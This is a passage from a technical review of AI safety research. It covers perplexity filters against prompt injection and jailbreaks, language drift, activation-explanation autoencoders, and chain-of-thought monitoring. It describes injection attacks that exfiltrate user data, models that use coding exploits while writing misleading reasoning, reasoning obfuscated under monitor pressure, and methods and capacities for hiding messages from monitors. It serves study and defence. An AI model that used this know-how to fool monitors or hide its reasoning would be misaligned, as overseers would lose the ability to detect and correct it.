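Later tests have mostly covered indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. In Google DeepMind's main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise recent emails, one of which contains text designed to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. The perplexity filter scores only the retrieved email. For comparison, the researchers also asked Gemini whether the text contained an injection. The table gives the share of attacks that each method detected on two versions of Gemini 1.5. None of these attacks had been adapted to the defences.

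| Type of attack | Perplexity filter, Flash | Perplexity filter, Pro | Gemini's own judgement, Flash | Gemini's own judgement, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish from automatic search | 75% | 69% | 69% | 100% |
| Readable, first method | 0% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Readable, second method | 0% | 0% | 88% | 99% |
| False alarms | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The filter detected gibberish attacks about as well as the smaller model's own judgement did, but it detected none of the readable attacks. A better window size can't fix that, but it did improve detection of gibberish. In a separate trial, a 20-token window worked best, catching 90% of gibberish attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

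Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, compared ten existing detectors with one of their own. They report the error rate of GPT-2 perplexity at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of harmless texts flagged. This rate was between 21% and 40% on three kinds of machine-optimised injection. On five kinds of hand-written injection, it was between 55% and 60%, which is worse than chance, so these injections must have had, if anything, lower perplexity than the harmless texts. One likely reason is that the harmless texts included spam, hate speech and ungrammatical sentences, while the injections were plain instructions. Chen and colleagues have an interest in rival methods performing badly, but their result for readable attacks agrees with Google DeepMind's.

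*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) found the same with jailbreaks that users type in directly. The audit used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and Discord. Many of them wrap a forbidden request in a role-play or a hypothetical story. Testing each prompt on six open models at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful attacks.

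The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, so the result is less precise than it looks. If the 100 were a random sample of such prompts, zero detections would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. Pratap and colleagues also say that no threshold could have caught these attacks without discarding most harmless traffic, but they didn't measure false alarms on harmless prompts. They call the problem "a deployment failure rather than a design failure". The filter works on the attacks it was built for, and Alon and Kamfonas had already said that it fails on hand-written ones. Fluent requests have low perplexity, so the filter doesn't flag them, and the same is true of fluent text that carries hidden information.

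Attackers can also optimise for fluency. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0, attacks adapted to a perplexity filter succeeded 62% to 75% of the time.

### Why a small false-alarm rate is still too high

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, 100 of them adversarial, and its filter wrongly flags 10% of the rest, or about 100,000 prompts. Even if the filter also catches all 100 adversarial prompts, only about one in 1,000 flagged prompts is adversarial. A team that can check 1,000 flagged prompts a day would need about 100 days to review them all.

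The table repeats the calculation for lower rates, again on the generous assumption that the filter catches every attack.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 3.8% | about 38,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.04% | about 400 | 20% |

Google DeepMind chose the 1% rate. The 3.8% comes from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested leading language models as detectors of injections in web pages. It was the lowest false-alarm rate that any of them reached, so the problem isn't peculiar to perplexity. The model was Claude Opus 5.5, and its rate ranged from 3.8% to 4.8% depending on how the page was presented.

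NVIDIA reports the 0.04% for its check on the beginning and end of a prompt, measured on a mostly English collection of harmless prompts. At that rate, a human could review every alarm. But the check is designed to detect gibberish, so the assumption that it catches every hostile prompt matters a great deal. If only ten of the 100 hostile prompts contain gibberish, the filter catches ten at most and misses the other 90, and about 2% of its alarms are correct.

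### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms affect some users more than others, because short prompts with code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words tend to score high. The misspelt film review from the first section would have been flagged at Alon and Kamfonas's best threshold. In their data, one-word messages such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks" got no valid score, presumably because GPT-2 needs at least one earlier token to predict from. Such messages make sense in a conversation, so a filter should score them together with what came before.

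NVIDIA warns that its checks will produce "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code". Part of the cause is the reference model, GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English web pages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study on detecting machine-written text, found that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable probability estimates for other languages. GPT-2's false-alarm rate was also about six percentage points higher than that of GPT-Neo, which was trained on more varied data. A newer multilingual reference model should reduce the difference between languages, though it would still predict a rare language less accurately than English.

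The overall false-alarm rate can hide this. Suppose 1% of a service's users write in a language that the reference model handles badly, and the filter blocks half of their prompts. This adds only half a percentage point to the overall rate. Neither NVIDIA nor Alon and Kamfonas publish false-alarm rates by language, so the size of the burden on such users is unknown. Developers could measure it by setting the threshold on a sample of ordinary traffic and checking the rate separately for each language, for code, and for text with many spelling mistakes. Google DeepMind notes that a single threshold may not suit all topics. Separate thresholds would help, but a looser threshold for code gives attackers a reason to make their attacks look like code.

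### What the filter can contribute

A false alarm does less damage if the flagged prompt isn't rejected outright. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to a second defence, or using the flags to find users who attack repeatedly. They tested one such defence, in which ChatGPT paraphrases the prompt, which usually removes a gibberish suffix. On the Vicuna model, this cut the success rate of attacks from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. Paraphrasing only flagged prompts limits this loss to those prompts.

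The filter also takes little computation. Google DeepMind points out that it may need no extra computation, because a model already calculates token probabilities when it processes a prompt. NVIDIA runs a separate copy of GPT-2 large, which takes about a tenth of a second per prompt on a graphics processor.

NVIDIA combines this check with one that treats low perplexity as suspicious. The second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it tends to flag long, fluent prompts, including many role-play jailbreaks. At the default setting it catches 31% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.4% of other prompts, often long instructions like those developers write for their own chatbots. Low perplexity is evidently an even weaker sign of an attack than high perplexity.

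Readable attacks call for defences that check the meaning of the text or the model's next action, but these can fail too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two classifiers trained to detect injections. One wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. The other caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts. The strongest defence in Google DeepMind's tests checks only whether the model's next action makes sense given the user's request, without examining the suspicious text. For example, it raises an alarm if the model tries to send an email in response to "summarise my emails". Attacks adapted to this check succeeded at most 3% of the time. The check would be less useful if the user had asked Gemini to forward some emails, because the attacker's action would then look plausible.

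A model's training also affects how often attacks succeed. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, two of the six models accounted for about nine in ten of the successful attacks in the perplexity test.

A perplexity filter adds to these defences by making attacks with gibberish suffixes harder. These suffixes appeal to attackers because they can generate them in bulk with a program, without any writing skill, and reuse them on other models. With a filter in place, an attacker has to run a harder search or give up on automatic gibberish. But an attacker who can copy a working role-play prompt from a public forum loses almost nothing by switching to it, so the filter is most useful on a model that already resists such prompts.

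## Experiments on keeping messages between models in natural language

Developers can also apply a likelihood score to messages that one model writes for another. When two models train together and earn reward only for success at a shared task, they can succeed using any code they both learn, so messages that start out as ordinary English can stop being English. Researchers call this language drift. A language-model score can keep the messages fluent. If experimenters have something to check each message against, they can test whether the fluent messages also keep their meaning.

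### A translation game

The game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* had two small translation networks. The first translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. Each had already been trained for its step on human translations. During the game, the first network's reward rose with the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, while the second kept learning to translate whatever the first wrote. Neither was given correct English sentences during the game, but the researchers had one for every French sentence, so they could measure how far the English had drifted.

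To keep the English fluent, they added its log-likelihood under a separate language model to the first network's reward:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta \log p_{LM}(\text{English})$$

Here p_B is the second network's probability, and β sets how much fluency counts. The sentences were captions of photographs, so the meaning of the English message could also be checked against the right photograph. In some runs, the reward also included a score for how well the two fitted, given by a network that matches captions to photographs. Tying words to something outside language in this way is called grounding.

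The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those of a human translation. The scores for joint training are averages over three runs.

| Training during the game | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, photographs | 14.2 | 26.2 |
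| Both, language model of Wikipedia text | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, language model of Wikipedia text, photographs | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Both, language model of captions | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both, language model of captions, photographs | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Without a constraint, the German score improved but the English score fell by more than half. The language model trained on Wikipedia text recovered about nine of the 15 lost points, and the one trained on captions recovered nearly 13. Adding photographs raised the score by another one or two points. That gain is about the size of the variation between runs, although a paired test over individual sentences found it significant.

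The paper illustrates the danger with an imaginary pair of agents that use "democracy is a political system" to mean "2 elephants and 1 lion". A likelihood score allows this because the sentence is good English. The real networks drifted much less, probably because they started from translations and had no reason to reassign every sentence. The likelihood score was the main reason their English stayed close to the human version, so fluency did help preserve at least some of the meaning.

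But BLEU counts matching words, so a caption with one wrong noun still scores well. The language model trained on captions also had an advantage, because the correct English sentences were captions. A language model trained on both kinds of text, and so on more data, recovered less of the English than the one trained only on captions. With a likelihood score alone, word frequencies also drifted from those of the original English, and adding the photographs brought them closer.

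### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a guessing game. A speaker and a listener see the same two pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker describes the target, and both earn a point if the listener picks it and lose one otherwise. The pictures came from a set of 10,000 artificial scenes with about six human captions each.

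Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift:

- In structural drift, the messages stop being well-formed English.
- In semantic drift, they are well-formed but no longer true of the picture.
- In pragmatic drift, they are well-formed and true, but the speaker and listener use them in a private way that a human listener misreads.

Suppose two pictures both show Jenny and Mike sitting near a bear, and only one has an owl. A speaker and listener that train together could settle on "Jenny is scared of the bear" for the picture with the owl and "Jenny and Mike are sitting" for the other. The trained listener would always pick the right picture, but a human would have to guess because both sentences are true of both pictures.

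A likelihood constraint under a general language model discourages only structural drift. If the reference is a captioning model that receives the target picture as input, the constraint also discourages false captions. Neither reference prevents pragmatic drift, which is a case of the hidden-information problem, because the messages are still ordinary, accurate captions.

In a test with human players, fluent and accurate captions often worked even when they weren't chosen to help the listener. When the speaker passed on a random human caption of the target, listeners picked the right picture 92% of the time for easy pairs and 81% for difficult ones, compared with 50% for guessing. When the speaker could see both pictures and choose the most helpful caption, the figures rose to 100% and 97%. A speaker can therefore improve by learning which true sentence to choose, but the freedom to choose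 also makes private signals possible.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared several ways of training a speaker. One fine-tuned a captioning model on the game's reward, with a KL penalty towards the original model. Another froze the captioning model, drew 20 captions from it, and trained only the part that chooses among them. This method is closely related to best-of-n sampling, so it can't make any caption more than 20 times as likely as it was under the captioning model. It communicated better with human listeners than the other methods did. The cap makes gibberish and false captions unlikely if the captioning model rarely writes them, but a choice among 20 captions can still convey the one bit needed to tell two pictures apart.

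They also varied whether the listener learned together with the speaker or was trained beforehand on human captions and then kept fixed. They expected a fixed listener to cause less drift. It cannot adapt to new meanings, so the speaker has to use words as the listener already interprets them. But a fixed listener can still have errors that the speaker learns to exploit.

### Putting activations into words

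As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which people cannot read directly. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a way to turn activations into words. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. For an activation h and a description z, from which the reconstructor produces ĥ(z), the verbalizer's basic reward is

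$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

The two models train together, as the speaker and listener did in some runs of the guessing game. The reward does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English.

Two measures keep the text readable. The first is a warm start, in which both models learn from text written by Claude before reinforcement learning begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude, the company's model, to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be using at that point to predict the next word. In practice, Claude's answers were summaries of the snippets. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

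The second measure is a KL penalty on the verbalizer. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained the system on three open models. They describe the penalty's reference model as the verbalizer at the end of the warm start. The penalty therefore discourages the verbalizer from moving away from a model that imitates Claude's summaries. Without a warm start, the verbalizer's first descriptions were nonsensical, so a penalty towards that version would have preserved little readable English.

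Researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour. But their writing quality declined steadily during training, so the penalty and the warm start only slowed the drift. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used the logarithm of the reconstruction error in the reward, and in informal experiments, removing the logarithm gave much better writing at the same level of reconstruction.

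### What survives rewording

A description could be readable and still carry most of its information in a code, for instance in the order of its points or the choice between synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect didn't grow during training. Summarizing them in two or three sentences or rewriting them to remove contradictions made reconstruction much worse, but these changes also remove content.

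This is good evidence that the exact wording doesn't contain a code. It doesn't show that the content is true, because translation into French preserves the meaning of false statements too. Many statements in the descriptions are false. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Of the claims made by Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of those about a text's theme were correct, as were 28% of those about people and other named things and 24% of those about details.

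Most of the false claims are at least close to the subject, and these seem to help the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, reconstruction suffered most from the loss of true claims, then false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. The differences were noisy, so the effect of deleting a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true.

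In Anthropic's runs, the share of false claims stayed about the same as training continued, even though true claims help reconstruction more. In Lek and colleagues' reruns, claims that the text contradicted or didn't support became more common as reconstruction improved. They made up 78% to 84% of all claims by the end, and 76% to 93% in four verbalizers that Anthropic had released. This measure is strict because it also counts correct statements about the model's internal state if the text doesn't support them. But many of the claims are plainly wrong. For example, one source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three other names for him.

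The same descriptions became more informative to a trained reader even as they became less true. Lek and colleagues gave another language model only the description and asked it questions about the source text, then repeated this with the description of a very similar text for which the answer was different. After the warm start, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong description did, on a geometric average. Within a few hundred training steps, this rose to three to 11 times. At the end, the model could also pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

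### Starting from false descriptions

A follow-up experiment in 2026 tested how much of the truth in these descriptions comes from the warm start. It used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed what Claude wrote for the warm start. In the main test, Claude had to pick out the important features of each snippet and then state something related but entirely false. Claude mostly did this, though it nearly always quoted the snippet's last words correctly. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, it claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

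After reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was true of the text. The researchers called true claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing what happens inside the model.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
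| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start barely reduced reconstruction quality, yet 99.3% of the resulting claims were implausible. The normal system lost nearly two thirds of its plausible claims during training. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

There are two likely explanations for how false text can carry so much information, and both may be right. One is that a few true details carry most of it. The last paragraph of a description usually deals with the text's final word, and the false descriptions also got this word right. An autoencoder warm-started on these last paragraphs alone reached 0.67. The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude invents different things for different texts, the reconstructor can learn which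 inventions go with which texts. The rewording tests might not expose such a code, because it lies in what the sentences claim.

Training did remove material that carried no information. In another run, every warm-start description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it reliably, and reinforcement learning eliminated it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead wove a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that were the same for every activation took space from words that could improve reconstruction.

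These runs used one small, rather old model and 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Anthropic's released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, explains somewhat more of the variance, 0.752 according to its card. The version for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims than any of these, although it explained only 0.61 of the variance. The follow-up therefore says that its results cast doubt on the method if they hold at larger scale. Lek and colleagues also found the decline during training in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but they didn't repeat the false start.

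### What the penalty can preserve

The follow-up's only important change to the training configuration was the number of documents, so the KL penalty presumably applied in these runs too. In the false-start run, its reference would then have been a verbalizer that had learned to write falsehoods. If a true and a false description reconstruct the activation equally well, the true one keeps whatever advantage or disadvantage it had under the reference, as with the faulty checker that accepts right and wrong answers alike. The penalty adds no preference for truth and can even discourage true descriptions. Only 0.08% of claims were plausible under the false-start reference, so always making a plausible claim would require a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.0008), or about 7.1 nats, for a single claim. Under the normal reference, where 21% were plausible, the minimum is 1.6 nats.

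The penalty also does not guarantee that the verbalizer will stay as truthful as the reference. If false descriptions earn more reward, training makes them more likely, which may be why plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The penalty seems to have been weak compared with the reward, because the verbalizer dropped the sentence about Carthage almost at once. If the reference left that sentence out once in 1,000 descriptions, always leaving it out would mean a divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference. A heavier penalty might have preserved the sentence and more of the plausible claims.

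This reasoning assumes that the rewards are fixed, but they change as the reconstructor learns. In the false-start run, the reconstructor had learned from the beginning to rebuild activations from false statements, so false statements earned good rewards. The starting text therefore influenced both the reward and the reference. None of the runs varied the penalty, so its effect cannot be separated from the reconstructor's.

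### Rewarding true claims

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the descriptions by changing the reconstruction reward. Their reconstructor uses the description to remove noise from a copy of the activation. Unlike the original reward, this one can credit a description for ruling out some possible activations even if the average of the possible activations stays the same. On three models, the new method kept most of the gain in useful information, slowed the growth of unsupported claims and produced fewer writing defects than the original. But it still rewards any claim that helps predict the activation, even a false one.

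In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 500 steps of normal training on the open model Qwen3-8B with 50 steps in which a language model checked the verbalizer's descriptions against the source text. It rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss was that the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. Like the photographs in the translation game, the source text provided a check on meaning that a likelihood score doesn't.

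They also found that longer training on reconstruction can make descriptions less useful. Reconstruction kept improving throughout training, but the descriptions got better and then worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model was using on a maths problem. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall when they trained policies against a proxy reward model.

Checks against the source text are of limited use because auditors mostly want to know things the text doesn't contain, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that false claims about a model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and seek confirmation by other methods. In one case, an early version of Claude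 Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in their original language.

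## Experiments on hidden and readable reasoning

A chain of thought is in effect a message from a model to itself that a monitor also reads. Suppose a model should write a general program but instead hard-codes the answers to the tests it knows about. Its chain of thought can fail to reveal this to the monitor in three ways. It may be a jumble of fragments that nobody can follow. It may be a clear plan for a general program that had no effect on the code. Or it may look like ordinary remarks whose wording encodes which answers to insert.

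A fluency penalty can detect the jumbled reasoning, which is improbable under the reference model, but not the plan unrelated to the program that follows, because the penalty scores only the reasoning. A penalty on likelihood alone also misses information encoded in the wording, though a KL budget for each prompt would limit how much could be encoded.

### Unreadable reasoning

The unreadable passages in the reasoning of models like R1 seem to be useful. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites the finding that removing them considerably lowered performance. But *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also found that Claude models wrote noticeably more legible reasoning, so a strong reasoning model doesn't have to drift this far.

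Sullivan and Koller prove that training on a fixed set of worked examples limits how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language, but rewarding only correct final answers does not. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. From this they conclude that developers may be unable to make the most capable models easier to monitor without worsening their performance.

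The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the KL divergence of human language from the model, the reverse of the usual KL penalty, so drift is high mainly when the model rarely writes things that people write. A model that wrote human text half the time and gibberish otherwise would have a drift of at most 0.69 nats. A model that only reproduced people's correct solutions would have infinite drift, because people sometimes get the answer wrong and the model never would. If people answer a question correctly half the time, a model can be right 99% of the time with a drift of only 1.6 nats, while using only reasoning that a person would write.

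The argument is stronger for problems that people can't solve. A model that kept people's mistaken reasoning but followed it with correct answers would have changed what the reasoning means. But the model could instead write a new argument that is both correct and readable. Sullivan and Koller say they have not tested the effect of a cap and don't know how much reward a model would lose in practice under a given cap.

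Sullivan and Koller tested whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to follow than training on worked examples does. They trained three small models on school maths problems with each method. Three other models then guessed each final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. For the Qwen model there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, so it mainly had to learn to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift comes from learning something new, but with only three models it is hard to separate that explanation from other differences between the models.

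Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning from different random seeds also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than models trained on worked examples did. A second model trained on the same task may therefore be a poor monitor.

Directly rewarding illegibility does not easily produce useful unreadable reasoning. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a small model earned reward both for correct answers and for reasoning that was hard to read. Even the longest runs, with up to four million generated answers, performed far worse than very short runs with legible reasoning.

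An automatic check can also miss plainly unreadable text. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that answered a Thai maths question in a mixture of English and Chinese. A language detector rated the response as more than 99.9999% Thai. A likelihood score would probably do better, since switching languages mid-sentence is improbable in most text.

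### Readable reasoning that did not drive the answer

To test whether a reasoning step mattered, researchers can stop the model just before the step, let it finish many times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then repeat this with the step included. If 60% of the continuations reach that answer without the step and 95% with it, the step raised the probability by 35 percentage points. A step that leaves the figure at 60% made no measurable difference, even if it sounds sensible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance by this change in probability.

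In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues applied a similar test to two open models. When the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS judged ethical dilemmas, only 15% of its chains of thought contained a passage that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. The figure was 42% for the 120-billion-parameter version on hard science questions. The remaining chains of thought may still have affected the answer, because many small shifts can add up and the test can confirm only large ones. But a reader could not have told from the text which passages mattered.

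No published experiment seems to have applied a KL or likelihood penalty to the reasoning tokens alone. UK AISI came closest by comparing a KL penalty on all tokens with one on the answer only. The researchers told a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model about three exploits in a coding environment and asked it not to use them. The problems were so hard that the model solved fewer than 2% of them without an exploit, and during training it learned to use the exploits anyway.

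Without a penalty, the Olmo model discussed the exploits in its reasoning. With a KL penalty on all tokens, it reasoned about an honest solution and then used an exploit more often than without it, in each of three repeats. A Qwen model of the same size showed this mismatch about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. When the penalty covered only Olmo's code, mismatches were about half as common as when it covered both code and reasoning.

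UK AISI attributes this to the exploits being simple enough to use without written reasoning. Reasoning about them therefore earned no extra reward, while the KL penalty favoured what the original model would have written, which was an honest attempt. The penalty had this effect even though it contributed only about 2% to 3% of the training loss. Divergence on reasoning tokens was also much lower in runs with misleading reasoning than in runs with accurate reasoning, so the misleading text was better by the standard of naturalness.

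*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related argument about models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own sampled answers. Every token that departs from the reference adds to the penalty. Changing a short answer therefore adds a smaller penalty than changing the long reasoning before it, provided the model can change one without the other.

UK AISI calls its study preliminary. The same three exploits worked on every problem, which made them easy to memorise, and the researchers don't know whether the leading developers use a KL penalty on reasoning. But existing models can often use an exploit without writing out their reasoning. In a separate test on environments with known exploits, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini almost always found the exploits without doing so.

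A small penalty for mismatched reasoning made nearly all of Olmo's reasoning match its code, but the model still used the exploits. Models whose reasoning was open about the exploits misbehaved about three times as often in other tests as those with misleading reasoning. UK AISI suggests that reasoning about an exploit may make the bad behaviour generalise further. It is unsure whether rewarding faithful reasoning would eventually teach a model to satisfy the judge rather than reason faithfully.

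That worry has a precedent. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning, penalising reasoning that the monitor flagged. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* recounts that this can lead to reasoning whose bad behaviour the monitor no longer detects. Penalising only bad outputs can do the same. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too, and such reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The size of the effect in large training runs is uncertain. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's case mostly but not completely reassuring.

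### Rewriting text to remove hidden information

Roger and Greenblatt provided the first measured defence against codes in ordinary wording. Their experiment with 18 bland opening sentences had shown that such a code can be useful to a model. The model had to infer a user's political views from an indirect clue and then give the answer the user would like. It did this better when its opening sentence encoded the intermediate result than when it answered directly. Choosing among the same sentences at random did not improve its performance, so the benefit came from the code. In two of six runs, the model did not learn to use the code accurately.

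The proposed defence is to have a trusted model reword the text without changing its meaning. The trusted model should be weaker than the one it checks, so that it can't recognise the hidden information and carry it over into the new version. In most of the tests, GPT-4 hid the messages and GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the text.

Rewriting can miss some codes because the rewriter has to keep anything that might be part of the meaning. For example, it may leave an invented technical term in place because it can't distinguish the term from a real one. Roger and Greenblatt therefore also penalised answers that looked abnormal or suspiciously hard to rewrite. This penalty is similar to a fluency penalty, but they used it alongside rewriting, which handles codes that look normal.

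To measure how much information survived, they put a random message of n bits into each answer, had the other model rewrite it, and ran a decoder on the result. They counted the fraction f of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly and assumed that the rest were completely scrambled. The capacity in bits per answer is then

$$C = n - h(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1), \qquad h(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

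Here h(f) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a message got through. For long messages the capacity is close to fn. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit message one time in ten, the formula gives 2.5 bits. The formula somewhat underestimates the capacity because it counts a partly recovered message as lost, but two other estimation methods gave similar results.

With rewriting and the penalty on abnormal answers, the best code carried at most about three bits per kilobyte of text. The ideal code described earlier hides about three bits per token, or about 750 bits per kilobyte at four characters per token.

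At three bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of reasoning can still hide 300 bits. Roger and Greenblatt suggest rewriting the reasoning at several points as the model produces it, so that the model never has much hidden information to build on. The three-bit limit holds only if their codes were at least as good as any that a model would learn. They tried to ensure this by writing programs that could call language models freely, but they did not test attempts to manipulate the rewriter. They also point out that rewriting doesn't make reasoning more faithful, since the reworded text can still present a clear plan that had no influence on the answer.

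### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

Hiding a given message in text is easier for a model than hiding its reasoning there, because to reason it must also read back what it has hidden and use it for the next step. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared the two. In most of the tests, a model was given a rule for recording numbers in an ordinary-looking answer to an unrelated question. In some tests the prompt supplied the numbers, and in others the model had to compute them one after another. Another model scored how suspicious each answer looked.

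With reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to hide given numbers almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to compute the numbers itself, it recorded only 69% correctly after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the first number right but was close to guessing from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues see the same pattern in models that had only a few examples to learn from, and think these models work out the first few steps internally and then merely write them down. Supervised training on correct examples did better, but where it succeeded, learning hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide messages. Several models never learned hidden reasoning on some tasks.

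The exception was a repetitive task full of arbitrary choices, which leaves much more room for a code. The Qwen model learned to reason in hidden form on this task within about 20 steps. GPT-5.5 needed only a few examples and got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% when it could write nothing down. In a harder version of the test, training rewarded only the final result. The 35-billion-parameter model learned nothing, but one with 397 billion parameters was always right by step 30.

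These experiments gave the models far more help than ordinary training would. When the Qwen model had to invent its own rule on ordinary questions, it quickly learned to hide messages, but its hidden reasoning stayed barely above chance. Schulz and colleagues say nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a released model. They also note that Baker and colleagues had shown that a model suppressed reasoning a monitor penalised, but not that it used the altered text to compute anything.

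When a task involves many arbitrary choices, rewriting may help little more than a fluency penalty, because a faithful rewrite keeps any choices that are part of the answer's content.

### Tying the answer to the reasoning

If reasoning reveals nothing about the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals, it can't help a monitor predict the answer's properties. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this precise. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning, and b the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats. Then even an ideal monitor can gain at most this much accuracy from reading the reasoning:

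$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{2\,I(b; z \mid x)}$$

For example, with 0.02 nats of shared information, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. The reasoning shares at least as much information with the whole answer as it does with b. Shared information between reasoning and answer is therefore necessary for monitoring, but it is not sufficient, because the reasoning might reveal a program's variable names and nothing about whether the program cheats.

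A real monitor can perform worse than the ideal one because it misinterprets what the reasoning implies about the answer or misjudges whether such an answer counts as cheating. If a model reasons in a private code, the best monitor may be a copy of that model, since it interprets the text in the same way.

The training objective rewards reasoning that makes its own answer easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and answer y. With |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, pair i earns

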